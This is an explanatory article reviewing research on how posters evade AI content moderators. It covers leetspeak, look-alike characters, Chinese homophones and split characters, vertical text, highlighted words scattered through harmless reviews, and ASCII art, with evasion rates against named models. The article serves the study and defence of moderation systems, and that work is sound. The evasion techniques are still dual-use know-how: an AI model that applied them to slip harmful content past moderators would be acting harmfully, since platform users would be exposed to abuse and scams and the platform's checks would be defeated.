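# How well language-model moderators withstand deliberate evasion by posters

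## How automated moderation works and how posters evade it

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do with them. A few volunteers can moderate a small forum by reading everything, but a large platform receives far more posts than its staff could read, so software makes most of the first decisions. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's reviewers at first looked at whatever users reported, but by 2020 software was finding violations in many areas without a user report.

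In the last few years, platforms have started using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to moderate posts. A *language-model moderator* is a large language model that reads a post, usually alongside a written policy, and decides whether the post breaks the rules. Some posters use *evasion*, deliberately changing how they express a rule-breaking post so that a moderator passes it while readers still understand it.

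### One post's route through the pipeline

Suppose someone writes "Anyone who voted for this is an idiot" on a platform that bans personal insults. An automated moderator first checks the comment and returns either a verdict (safe or unsafe) or a score, such as 0.84 out of 1 for toxicity. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement as a tiered pipeline, in which software screens everything and people review the cases it cannot classify with confidence.

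The platform then has to turn the score into an action. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a review team, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). A platform might delete everything that scores above 0.95, publish everything below 0.40 and send the rest to human reviewers. These cut-offs are invented, but a platform that works from scores needs a pair like them. The comment about voters, which scored 0.84, would go to a reviewer. At Meta, each reviewer has a queue of posts and evaluates them one by one, according to the company's *How review teams work*.

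The other trigger for moderation is a user report. Meta lets its software act on a reported post whenever it can analyse the content, so a person may never read it. If the platform removes the post, its author can appeal, and people decide some of these appeals. For example, under the rules in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision when a user appeals after their account is disabled.

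Posts are sent for review when the model is in doubt, so a disguised post that it confidently labels "safe" skips the queue, and no reviewer sees it unless a reader reports it. Readers who came for the banned goods rarely do. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a test from 5,002 disguised posts that slipped past moderation on Chinese e-commerce, social-media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The collection therefore leaves out disguised posts that nobody reported.

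### Four kinds of moderator

A *keyword filter* is a list of banned words or patterns that software matches against the text of a post. If "idiot" is on the list, the filter catches both the comment about voters and a recommendation of Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*, because it matches characters without regard to meaning. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes such tools as effective on exact matches but easy to evade with small changes.

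A *trained classifier* learns from a large number of posts that people have labelled according to the platform's guidelines. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs fit the labels. Many of these classifiers build on BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that is small by present standards. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a scoring service from Google and its unit Jigsaw. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that Perspective's developers took millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

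The resulting score measures how closely a comment resembles those that raters disliked, so it also reflects other features common in those comments. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to associate the names themselves with toxicity and gave high scores to harmless comments. Changing the rules is also slow, because the classifier learns the policy only from the labels, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data after a revision is often impractical.

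*Guard models* such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models given further training on examples labelled safe or unsafe. They build on what the original model learned about wording and context by predicting text. They output a label or a probability, usually for a set of harm categories. A platform whose rules differ from those categories has to adapt the model to fit them.

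A general language model can moderate without such extra training. The platform puts its policy into the prompt, perhaps with a few examples of posts that do and don't break it, then adds the new post and asks for a verdict. It can change a rule by editing the policy text. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this "policy-as-prompt" and warn that replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing the punctuation, can change the model's answers. The only practical way to find out how a model has interpreted a policy is to compare its decisions with people's. Unlike older moderators, the model also receives the policy and the post as one stretch of text, so posters can try to instruct it by putting instructions in their posts.

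### Counting the mistakes

The table shows an invented moderator at work on 1,000 undisguised posts, of which 100 break the rules.

| | Moderator flags | Moderator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 27 | 873 | 900 |

*Recall*, also called the detection rate, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator flags. If it flags 80 of 100 such posts, its recall is 80% and its *miss rate*, the share it fails to flag, is 20%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable posts that it flags. If it flags 27 of 900 such posts, that rate is 3%.

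The moderator wrongly flags only 3% of acceptable posts, but because acceptable posts are so much more numerous, these make up 27 of the 107 posts it flags, or a quarter. Precision, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, is therefore about 75%. Many studies combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.77 here. Plain accuracy is a poor guide because a moderator that passed everything would be right on 900 posts of 1,000, compared with 953 for this one.

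A platform can usually increase recall by lowering the score at which it acts on a post, but this also produces more false positives. Meta said in 2022 that, at its scale, overly aggressive technology would remove millions of posts that break no rule.

Suppose posters disguise all 100 rule-breaking posts and the moderator passes 60. The *evasion rate*, the share of disguised rule-breaking posts that a moderator passes, is then 60%. The disguise doesn't account for all 60 passes, because 20 of the posts would have passed without it. A pass counts as a success for the poster only if people can still recognise the post's harmful meaning, which is called *intent preservation*. If readers recognise it in 45 of the 60, the *readable attack success rate* is 45 out of 100, or 45%.

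Jian and colleagues write the same condition as a formula. A rewritten post *x* succeeds when

$$b_x = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad c_x \ge 0.5,$$

where $b_x$ is 1 if the moderator passes the post and 0 if it does not, and $c_x$ is a score for how far the harmful intent remains recognisable. The readable attack success rate is the share of rewritten posts that meet both conditions. In their tests a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, assigns $c_x$. When the researchers checked a sample of passed posts against human judgement, the 0.5 threshold had a precision of 83.8%, so the measure is decent but a step removed from real readers. Yang and colleagues went to the readers directly and ran user studies with paid participants.

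### What the evader must achieve, and what the evader can see

The poster must therefore get the post past the moderator while keeping it understandable to readers. Either is easy alone, but changes that confuse software often confuse people as well. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) confined their automatic misspellings to the interior of words, on the evidence that readers depend more on the first and last letters. They also tried changes that made text visibly harder to read, reasoning that a determined poster will accept some effort on the reader's part. How much effort is tolerable surely depends on the audience. An insult has to be understood at a glance, whereas someone looking for an illegal casino may be willing to puzzle over an advert.

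Ordinary posters have no access to the model, its training data or the internal guidelines, so they learn only from what happens to their posts. Meta sums up its responses as "remove, reduce and inform". Posters can easily notice a removal or a warning, but reduction is harder to spot because the post stays up and fewer people see it. A post that seems untouched may therefore have evaded moderation, or the platform may have reduced its reach.

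Posters occasionally get feedback before they post. Perspective returned scores quickly enough for publishers to show them to commenters as they typed, and Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a setting that asks people whether they are sure when a draft scores above a threshold. This feedback is meant to make people reconsider, but it also lets evaders test different wordings without penalty.

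Without such a preview, every attempt is a real submission, and the poster may lose the post, some time, or eventually the account. To make repeated attempts harder, Hosseini and colleagues proposed temporarily blocking users who fail the threshold several times. But they also found that an edit that lowered one phrase's score usually lowered the scores of others, so a poster who finds a working edit soon spends less time and takes less risk on each post. Yang and colleagues' automated method needed only three queries to the moderator. The time and risk that attempts involve determine how realistic an adaptive test is, in which the evader revises each post after seeing the moderator's decision.

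### Who disguises their posts

The reported posts that Jian and colleagues collected fall into five categories, which are advertising and diverting traffic to other sites, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Much of this content is commercial. A scammer or spammer can write thousands of variants and have most of them removed, as long as a few reach customers, while an abuser may care about only one post aimed at one person.

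Other people disguise lawful speech because they expect a moderator to misjudge it. Someone who writes about their own religion has reason to worry that a classifier associates the religion's name with abuse. Using coded words to avoid such mistakes is called algospeak. State censorship produces similar behaviour for a different reason. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes Chinese political activists who replaced censored keywords with words that sound the same, to avoid keyword matching on the social network Weibo. They were evading a rule that did apply to them and that suppressed free speech.

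A moderator that treated disguise as proof of guilt would catch all of these people along with the scammers. Jian and colleagues avoid this by testing whether a moderator detects the harm in a rewritten post rather than the rewriting itself.

### From word lists to language models

The first automated tools were keyword filters and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known banned files. According to Palla and colleagues, moderation moved to machine learning in the 2010s. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together, helped software catch variants of a harmful phrase. BERT then made it possible to analyse each word in its context. Perspective appeared during this shift, in February 2017, and was adopted by researchers and by publishers including *The New York Times* and *El País*. *Bye Bye Perspective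 API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement.

The first demonstration of how to evade Perspective came in the month it launched. Hosseini and colleagues took nine sample sentences from its website and made small edits to the offending words, such as a misspelling, a stray punctuation mark or extra spaces. The edits lowered the sentences' toxicity scores from 79–91% to 2–20%. Perspective also erred in the other direction, still giving a score of 73% to a sentence after the researchers inserted "not" so that it denied that people who think differently are idiots. The test showed that the weakness existed, but nine hand-edited sentences are not enough to estimate how often an ordinary poster would have succeeded.

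Gröndahl and colleagues ran a more systematic test in 2018, applying six automated ways of altering text to seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research. The most effective attack removed the spaces between words and added one friendly word. It reduced the F1 scores of the five word-based classifiers to 0.01 or lower, while those of the two character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. A word-based classifier looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary, so it treats a run-together sentence as a single unknown item and the friendly word determines the result. A character-based classifier can still find many familiar fragments in the same text. Retraining on altered examples restored much of the performance lost to misspellings, but did almost nothing for word-based classifiers when the spaces were removed.

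They also repeated the 2017 edits on Perspective, and the same nine sentences now scored between 38% and 94%. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) claims that the service has not significantly improved since 2017. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 figures for misspellings, but it may be fair for negation, the paper's subject. Even after the update, the friendly-word attack brought all nine sentences to 37% or below, within the range that Perspective labelled unlikely to be toxic.

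All of these classifiers predate the general language models now replacing them, so the numbers do not apply to those models. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) compared Perspective with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, given only a prompt and at most a few examples. Perspective goes out of service after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool. On Discourse forums, customers already use a language-model feature for the same job.

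Meta is shifting moderation to language models on a far larger scale. In May 2025, the company said that language models were beginning to exceed human performance in select policy areas, according to the US public radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026, it was testing enforcement tools built on these models and planning to use fewer outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that language models had already replaced half of human review requests and that AI was due to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of the year.

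People disagree about whether the new moderators are better, even on ordinary posts. Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. The company replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both sides. They could both be right, since average accuracy can improve while accuracy in smaller languages gets worse. Meta's averages also include no separate figure for posts written to evade moderation.

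## Misspellings, leetspeak and look-alike characters

The oldest way to disguise a banned word is to spell it differently. Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar digits and symbols, goes back to the bulletin boards of the 1980s, and one theory is that users developed it to get past the operators' word filters. Researchers call such an edit a *perturbation*, a small change to a text's characters or words that should leave its meaning intact. Whether it gets past a language-model moderator depends largely on how the model divides text into units.

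### From letters to tokens

A program called a tokeniser splits text into *tokens*, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with its number in that vocabulary, so a language model receives numbers rather than letters. For each token, the model looks up a list of values that it learned in training, and all its further computation starts from those values. Developers usually build the vocabulary from the strings that occur most often in a large body of text, so a common word tends to get its own token, while a rare string is split into several.

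Because "idiot" is a common word, a tokeniser may well keep it whole, but it might split the rarer "1d10t" into "1", "d", "10" and "t". None of these tokens has a built-in connection to the token for "idiot", so the model has to infer the insult from what it learned about such fragments and from the surrounding words.

Fragmentation also makes disguised text fairly easy to spot. In this example the plain word has five characters per token and the altered one has 1.25. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses this ratio, with a threshold for each tokeniser, to separate obfuscated prompts from ordinary ones. The ratio detects unusual text whether or not it is harmful, so a serial number would presumably be flagged too.

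### One insult and three moderators

A keyword filter with "idiot" on its list passes "1d10t", because the characters differ. The platform can add the new spelling, but then it needs the others as well. Suppose posters write each *i* in three ways (the letter, a 1 or an exclamation mark), the *o* in two and the *t* in two, and leave the *d* alone. The number of spellings, counting the plain one, is

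$$3 \times 1 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 36.$$

Separators make the list much longer. If each of the four gaps between letters can be empty or hold a space or a full stop, every spelling has 3⁴ = 81 versions, and the list grows to 2,916 entries. Adding one look-alike from another alphabet for each of the five letters brings it to 23,328. In practice nobody types out such a list, since a single search pattern can include the alternatives for each letter. But loose patterns also match innocent text. For example, a pattern that ignores spaces finds "idiot" in "did I otherwise".

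Whether a trained classifier catches a disguised word depends on the units it splits text into. Classifiers built on BERT use sub-word tokens, which puts them between the word-based and character-based classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues tested. They learn which tokens are toxic mostly from labelled training posts. If few of those posts contained leetspeak, the fragments of "1d10t" are of little use in identifying the insult.

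*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alike letters from other alphabets on a related task, detecting AI-written text. The detector, a close relative of BERT called RoBERTa, caught every sample before any edits. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the samples escape. Replacing 20% let 41% escape, and further swaps added almost nothing. The swaps turn common tokens into rare ones, and this mechanism applies to moderation too, but the percentages don't, because a moderation verdict may depend on a single word.

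A general language model has been trained on far more of these fragments, because its training text includes plenty of typing errors and leetspeak. It can also use the rest of the sentence, so "you absolute 1d10t" leaves few plausible readings. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on text full of typos, text with the letters of nearly every word shuffled, and text with several times more invisible characters than visible ones. Many models still performed well, even where people could hardly read the text. These tests measured general ability, not moderation, but they suggest that heavy scrambling is a poor disguise, because a post may become unreadable to people while a model can still interpret it.

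### What the "Leet" study attacked

The highest evasion rates for character edits come from tests on older classifiers. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, report that their best attack evaded detection for 86.8% of hateful text. Despite its date, the paper cites nothing newer than 2019, and it tested two classifiers from that period, Perspective and HateSonar. HateSonar is an open-source library that uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted features of a text. The test posts were 20,705 tweets from 2014 and 2015.

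The 86.8% figure is for Perspective when tweets had both underscores in place of spaces and look-alike letters in their most toxic words. It counts every tweet whose score fell below the "toxic" threshold of 0.66, even if only to "maybe toxic". It also includes tweets that Perspective did not score because it did not recognise the language. Without the unscored tweets, the figure is 79.8%, which is fairer because a platform could send such posts to a reviewer.

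Underscores alone moved 78.5% of tweets out of the toxic band, and adding the look-alike letters that the paper calls leetspeak moved only about one more tweet in a hundred. HateSonar showed the same pattern, with 67.2% for underscores and 68.2% for the combination. Kahu and Ahuja suspect that both classifiers split text at spaces, which would turn a sentence joined by underscores into one long unknown word. Gröndahl and colleagues had found the same weakness by deleting the spaces.

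Edits inside words were less effective. Swapping two letters near the middle of the most hateful words moved 31.2% of tweets out of Perspective's toxic band and 20.9% out of HateSonar's. Inserting invisible characters into the most toxic word, which leaves the post looking unchanged to a reader, moved 46.9% and 40.6%. To check readability, the researchers showed sample sentences to their classmates, who all agreed that the hateful meaning remained. This is weak evidence, though few people would struggle to read a sentence with underscores in it.

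### Three attack tools and thirteen moderators

In a more recent comparison, Yang, Malloy and colleagues ran three established attack tools, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, against thirteen moderators, using short toxic sentences. All three tools find and alter the words that most affect a moderator's verdict. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and TextBugger adds tricks such as look-alike characters. TextFooler normally substitutes synonyms, but its results here are labelled "Homoglyph", the technical term for a look-alike character, so this version probably changed characters instead.

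The table gives each moderator's lowest and highest evasion rates among the three tools. It also gives the share of *undisguised* sentences that the moderator missed, from its best to its worst of five harm categories. The researchers report the category breakdown for ten of the thirteen moderators.

| Moderator | Evasion rate after edits | Miss rate without edits, by category |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.2–7.6% | 0–8.0% |
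| GPT-4o | 7.6–10.0% | 0–10.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite 2.0 | 8.4–12.4% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4–13.2% | – |
| Amazon Comprehend | 16.9–18.1% | 2.8–21.7% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 18.5–19.3% | 2.8–22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.9–21.7% | 0–24.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.9–23.3% | 2.3–25.4% |
| Enkrypt AI | 24.9–26.9% | 2.8–34.8% |
| Perspective | 32.4–32.8% | 5.6–38.4% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 32.9–33.7% | 11.4–39.1% |
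| ShieldGemma 9B | 37.8–38.2% | 25.0–55.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.3–62.6% | – |

GPT-4o missed about one in eleven of the altered texts, Perspective about one in three, and ShieldGemma 2B most of them. The study counts every miss as an evasion, including texts that the moderator would have missed without the edits. For all ten moderators with a breakdown by category, the evasion rate falls within the range of their miss rates on plain text. It is no higher than the miss rate for undisguised insults, the hardest category for all ten.

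The three tools also produce nearly the same figure on each moderator, never more than four points apart, as one would expect if most of the sentences that passed had needed no disguise. The edits may have had some effect, which can't be calculated exactly from the category rates, but the headline figures clearly overstate it. The 62% for ShieldGemma 2B is especially hard to interpret, because the larger ShieldGemma model missed between a quarter and a half of the plain sentences in most categories, and the smaller one may just be weak. All three tools were far less successful than the researchers' own attack, which uses layout and formatting.

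In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six moderators, including GPT-6 Astra. They avoided the baseline problem by counting only harmful chatbot requests that a moderator flagged when undisguised. Look-alike letters got some of these requests past every moderator except JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text.

### Homophones and split characters in Chinese

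Chinese gives posters more ways to disguise a word than an alphabet does, because a character has a shape, a sound and a meaning, and a poster can preserve one of these for the reader while changing the others. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of such disguises in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*. They took 2,533 toxic sentences, had GPT-4o-mini pick out the toxic terms, and disguised those terms in eight ways, changing about 28% of the characters. Human annotators rated the results for readability from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded sentences that scored below 3. They then tested nine language models on the rest.

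The table shows detection rates when the models received their instructions in Chinese.

| Disguise of the toxic term | Readability | o3-mini | All nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.8% | 72.5–91.8% |
| Traditional characters for simplified ones | 4.5 | 92.1% | 81.3–94.9% |
| Full pinyin, the sound in Latin letters | 4.4 | 80.7% | 60.0–94.0% |
| Characters in a different order | 3.8 | 76.4% | 63.8–89.9% |
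| Emoji | 3.9 | 71.0% | 58.4–90.2% |
| Characters of similar shape | 3.7 | 67.7% | 59.6–85.9% |
| Characters split into components | 3.5 | 67.3% | 56.0–83.0% |
| First letters of the pinyin | 3.5 | 57.1% | 41.7–79.1% |
| Homophones | 4.2 | 48.6% | 39.0–68.1% |

On average, disguise reduced the detection rate of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, from 91.8% to 70.1%. Because the undisguised rate is known here, most of the gap can be attributed to the edits. The effect varied widely by type of disguise. Homophones nearly halved o3-mini's detection rate, while traditional characters did not reduce it, presumably because models learn both simplified and traditional Chinese in training.

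Homophones are also the more worrying result because people read them easily. One test sentence called someone a traitor by using two characters that sound like the Chinese word for "traitor" but that the paper translates as "Korean rocket". GPT-4o found nothing toxic in it. A spelling like "1d10t" looks odd, which gives a model a reason to search for another reading, but a homophone consists of ordinary characters with established meanings, and the clue is a sound that the text does not spell out. Emoji can work the same way. In another example, GPT-4o read a pair of emoji that stood for "idiot" as expressions of patience and joy.

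Pinyin initials hurt detection almost as much, but their low readability score suggests a different explanation. "SR" can stand for "birthday" or "kill someone", so some posts are ambiguous, and a person might pass them too.

The models' country of origin made no clear difference. Qwen-turbo, from China's Alibaba, had the highest average detection rate on disguised text, at 85.6%, while DeepSeek-V3, also Chinese, had the lowest, at 59.5%. The language of the instructions mattered a good deal. GPT-4o's detection of homophones in the same sentences fell from 49.0% to 20.9% when the prompt was in English. A platform that writes one English policy for all its markets may therefore be making Chinese disguises more effective.

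### How newer models cope

Those nine models are now old. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested twelve newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on two visual disguises. One splits a character into its components, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. The other replaces the components with similar symbols from other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them correctly.

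The researchers compared each disguised sentence with its original under the same conditions to isolate the effect of the edit. Across 176,916 such pairs, the share of harmful sentences that models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points. Altering only the key words raised it more than altering only the surrounding words, and altering both raised it most, by 12.5 points. This fits the idea that models use intact context to work out a disguised word.

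Overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, even though the models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the originals, so they must also have corrected many earlier mistakes. Much of this change probably involves borderline sentences. The task had four labels, and two human annotators agreed on them only modestly (0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) before the researchers reconciled their answers.

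When the models read the sentences as text, symbols from other scripts were harder for them than split characters. On average, they kept 76.2% of their correct decisions with mixed scripts and 83.6% with split characters. Tokenisation is a likely reason, because the parts of a split character are often Chinese characters themselves, while mixed scripts are rarer in training text. When the models received the sentences as images, split characters were harder, and the averages were 78.1% for split characters and 80.7% for mixed scripts. Images preserve the resemblance that human readers rely on, but they also introduce recognition errors. Warning the models about unusual characters helped by only one or two percentage points.

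Disguising harmless posts also raised the false-positive rate by 4.7 points. A test that disguises only toxic sentences can't detect this, and a model could score well on it by flagging anything with strange spelling. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) guards against that by including disguised neutral sentences in its Korean dataset as well as toxic ones.

The evidence suggests that strong general models can read most English misspellings and simple leetspeak, at least when the rest of the sentence is intact. Look-alike characters still help some posts evade detection, and mixed scripts remain a measurable problem in Chinese. Homophones were the most effective disguise in the 2025 benchmark, but *SinoGlyphBench* did not test them separately, so it is unclear how much the models of late 2026 have improved at handling them.

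## Harmful text hidden by layout and formatting

A poster can also spell every word correctly and change only where the words appear or how they look. For example, someone could scatter the words "you are an idiot" through a positive hotel review and highlight them in yellow. A reader would notice the highlighted words and read the insult, but a text-only moderator would receive the review with four stray words and no highlighting.

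### What formatting reaches the moderator

Much of what a reader sees on a page appears only when a browser or app displays the text. Bold type, colour and highlighting are display instructions, which a platform may or may not pass on to the moderator. Google's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API*, the specification for requests to Perspective, defines a comment as a string of text that the platform can label as plain text or HTML. It has no field for colour or position on the page. Highlighting is therefore lost if the platform sends plain text, but arrives as extra tags around the word if it sends HTML.

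The moderator always receives capitals and special characters such as circled letters, because they are part of the text. It also receives spaces and line breaks, but only as items in a sequence, so it has to work out from them which letters will line up vertically.

Language models can miss toxic comments when key words are written vertically. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations*, show that Llama 3.1 8B's tokeniser encodes the word "vertical" as one token, but as 15 when the letters run down the page. They took 100 comments, half of them toxic, and set four key words in each one vertically. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% to 60%. In the one breakdown they give for these comments, recall fell from 86% to 28%, and false positives also fell slightly. The model was therefore mostly answering "not toxic" when it couldn't find the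 insult, rather than guessing at random.

Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose only to 66%. Three worked examples that reassembled the vertical words helped much more, and on two test sets they brought GPT-4 and GPT-4o close to their accuracy on normal text. These models could apparently read vertical words when shown how.

People don't need to be told to read vertical words downwards. In *VertAttack* (Rusert, 2024), an earlier test of the same trick on BERT-type classifiers, crowdworkers given no such instruction judged whether 100 film reviews were positive or negative. The majority of three workers was right on 77% of the reviews with vertical words and 81% of the originals.

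### Which arrangements people can read

The largest study of this kind of disguise is *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, in which Yang and colleagues hid short harmful sentences in harmless reviews. They varied three things:

- **Position:** the harmful words ran down the left, centre or right of the text, along one of two diagonals, or appeared at random places.
- **Size of the pieces:** the words stayed whole, split into chunks, or split into a mixture of chunks and single letters.
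- **Style:** the pieces were bold, coloured, highlighted, capitalised, written in circled letters, or partly replaced by underscores.

This gives 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 configurations. In the first round of the user study, 120 people compared pairs of texts and chose the one in which the harmful content was easier to recognise. Whole words did best, and bold and highlighting were the strongest styles. Underscores did worst, because they hid the message from people as well. The researchers kept the 21 highest-scoring configurations.

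In the second round, 250 people read 21 texts each on their phones, said whether they saw anything harmful, and typed out what they had found. Some who claimed full recognition had typed only a word or two, while others who claimed partial recognition had typed the whole sentence, so the researchers used the typed answers to correct these claims. After correction, recognition ranged from 72% to 92% across configurations and averaged 80%. Ten configurations reached at least 80%. The best, whole words highlighted and scattered at random, reached 92%, and the same arrangement in bold reached 85%.

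These readers knew they were looking for harmful language, so the figures are probably higher than they would be for someone scrolling through reviews. But in two further surveys that contained only harmless texts, people reported harmful content in just 2.7% and 3.4% of cases, so the readers were not simply answering "yes" to everything.

### Detection before and after

For the main test, the researchers used the configuration with 92% recognition and gave the attacker one attempt. The table shows the share of harmful sentences that each moderator detected, as a range from its worst category to its best. The five categories were hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults.

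| Moderator | Plain sentences | Hidden in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 60.9–88.6% | 11.6–16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92.0–100% | 6.8–11.8% |
| Perspective | 61.6–94.4% | 0.9–5.9% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78.3–97.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1–100% | 2.3–4.4% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 77.5–97.2% | 0–2.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.4–100% | 0–1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.6–97.7% | 0% |
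| Enkrypt AI | 65.2–97.2% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 44.9–75.0% | 0% |

No moderator detected more than 17% of the disguised sentences in any category, and three detected none. Detection fell far more than it did with character edits on the same moderators, and the drop had little relation to performance on plain text. Azure was among the weaker moderators on undisguised sentences but the strongest on disguised ones. This may simply be because it flags odd-looking text more readily. The table doesn't include a false-positive rate for harmless reviews with the same formatting, which would help test this.

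Four older classifiers built on BERT and related models showed a similar pattern. They detected 60–69% of the plain sentences, fewer than most of the moderators in the table, but still caught 15–20% of the hidden ones. Any advantage language models have in understanding context did not help them detect the hidden sentences.

The researchers also let the attacker try up to three configurations, stopping at the first that passed. This test included the three moderators missing from the table (GPT-3.5, Amazon Nova Lite 2.0 and ShieldGemma 2B). Evasion was then as high as 100%, using configurations in which at least 86% of readers recognised the text. Without highlighting, which some platforms don't offer, evasion still reached 100%, and at least 84% of readers recognised the text.

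The exact percentages vary between evaluation settings, as the researchers acknowledge. In a separate test with sentences of different lengths, the same highlighted arrangement evaded Azure about 99% of the time, compared with 83–88% in the table. A discrepancy of this size doesn't change the overall pattern, but it might change how the moderators rank.

### Dilution and formatting

A poster can scatter highlighted harmful words through an otherwise harmless review. Yang and colleagues found that mixing harmful text into harmless text without highlighting evaded Perspective about 70% of the time. The highlighted version evaded it 99% of the time.

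Perspective missed 38% of the plain insults, so dilution would account for about 32 percentage points of that 70%, slightly more than the 29 points added by formatting. Dilution is a more elaborate version of what Gröndahl and colleagues did in 2018, when they added a friendly word to hateful text. Mixing also separates words that were next to each other in the harmful sentence, which may matter more than the amount of harmless text. When the researchers varied the ratio of harmless to harmful words, evasion of both Perspective and Azure stayed above 90% throughout.

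The extra 29 points are harder to explain. If Perspective received plain text, the highlighted and unhighlighted versions of a post would have been identical and scored the same. Something else must have differed, perhaps tags around the highlighted words or the positions of those words. The paper does not describe how the researchers encoded highlighting in the text they sent to the moderators. The 99% is therefore a fair measure of the whole disguise, but weak evidence that highlighting itself confuses a moderator. Highlighting clearly helps the reader, who might otherwise take the scattered words for typing errors.

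### Why a stricter threshold doesn't help

Perspective and Azure return scores, so a platform could try to catch more disguised posts by acting on lower scores. The researchers normally counted a score above 0.5 as a detection. They then varied this threshold and measured how many disguised posts got through and how accurate the moderator was on an equal mix of harmful and harmless texts.

Changing the threshold made only a marginal difference unless the change was large enough to reduce accuracy sharply. (The paper states that lowering the threshold increases evasion, which must be a slip, since a lower threshold flags more posts.) The disguised posts' scores overlap with those of harmless text, rather than falling just under 0.5, where a small adjustment would have caught them. A threshold low enough to catch the hidden insults therefore also catches ordinary reviews. No threshold can fix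 this, because the moderator has lost the information that separates the two.

### How far the results apply to real platforms

The harmful sentences in the main test had at most ten words and came from AdvBench, a collection made for testing attacks on chatbots. Their length is probably not a serious limitation, because sentences of up to 20 words evaded Perspective and Azure just as well. The harmless text is a bigger concern. It came from reviews that gave the highest possible rating on sites such as TripAdvisor and Yelp, and such praise is very unlike abuse. A heated political thread would probably hide a harmful sentence less well. An insult also looks out of place in a hotel review, so a reader who notices it may well report it.

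Posters can only use the formatting that a platform supports. According to the researchers' survey of five platforms, YouTube comments allow bold and circled letters but not colour or highlighting, and Reddit shows highlights in grey instead of the yellow used in the study. X limits posts to 280 characters, which leaves little room for harmless text. Removing all formatting before publication would remove most of the cues, but not capital letters. About 80% of readers recognised a message in capitalised words down the left side.

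Finally, the study used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o as moderators, and both are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be better at noticing that a review contains words that don't belong. The study can't show whether they are, but its results do apply to the many cheap moderators and guard models that platforms can run on every post.

### Large letters made of small characters

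Posters can also draw a word in ASCII art, using rows of ordinary characters to form letters several lines tall. The text then doesn't contain the word's spelling. To read the word, a language model would have to reconstruct each letter's shape from characters that are far apart in the token sequence.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2024), in *Read Over the Lines*, built a test called ToxASCII from 26 toxic phrases, one for each letter of the alphabet, and 269 ASCII-art fonts. They tried it on ten language models:

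- o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI
- Llama 3.1 in two sizes from Meta
- Gemma 2 in two sizes from Google
- Phi 3.5 mini from Microsoft
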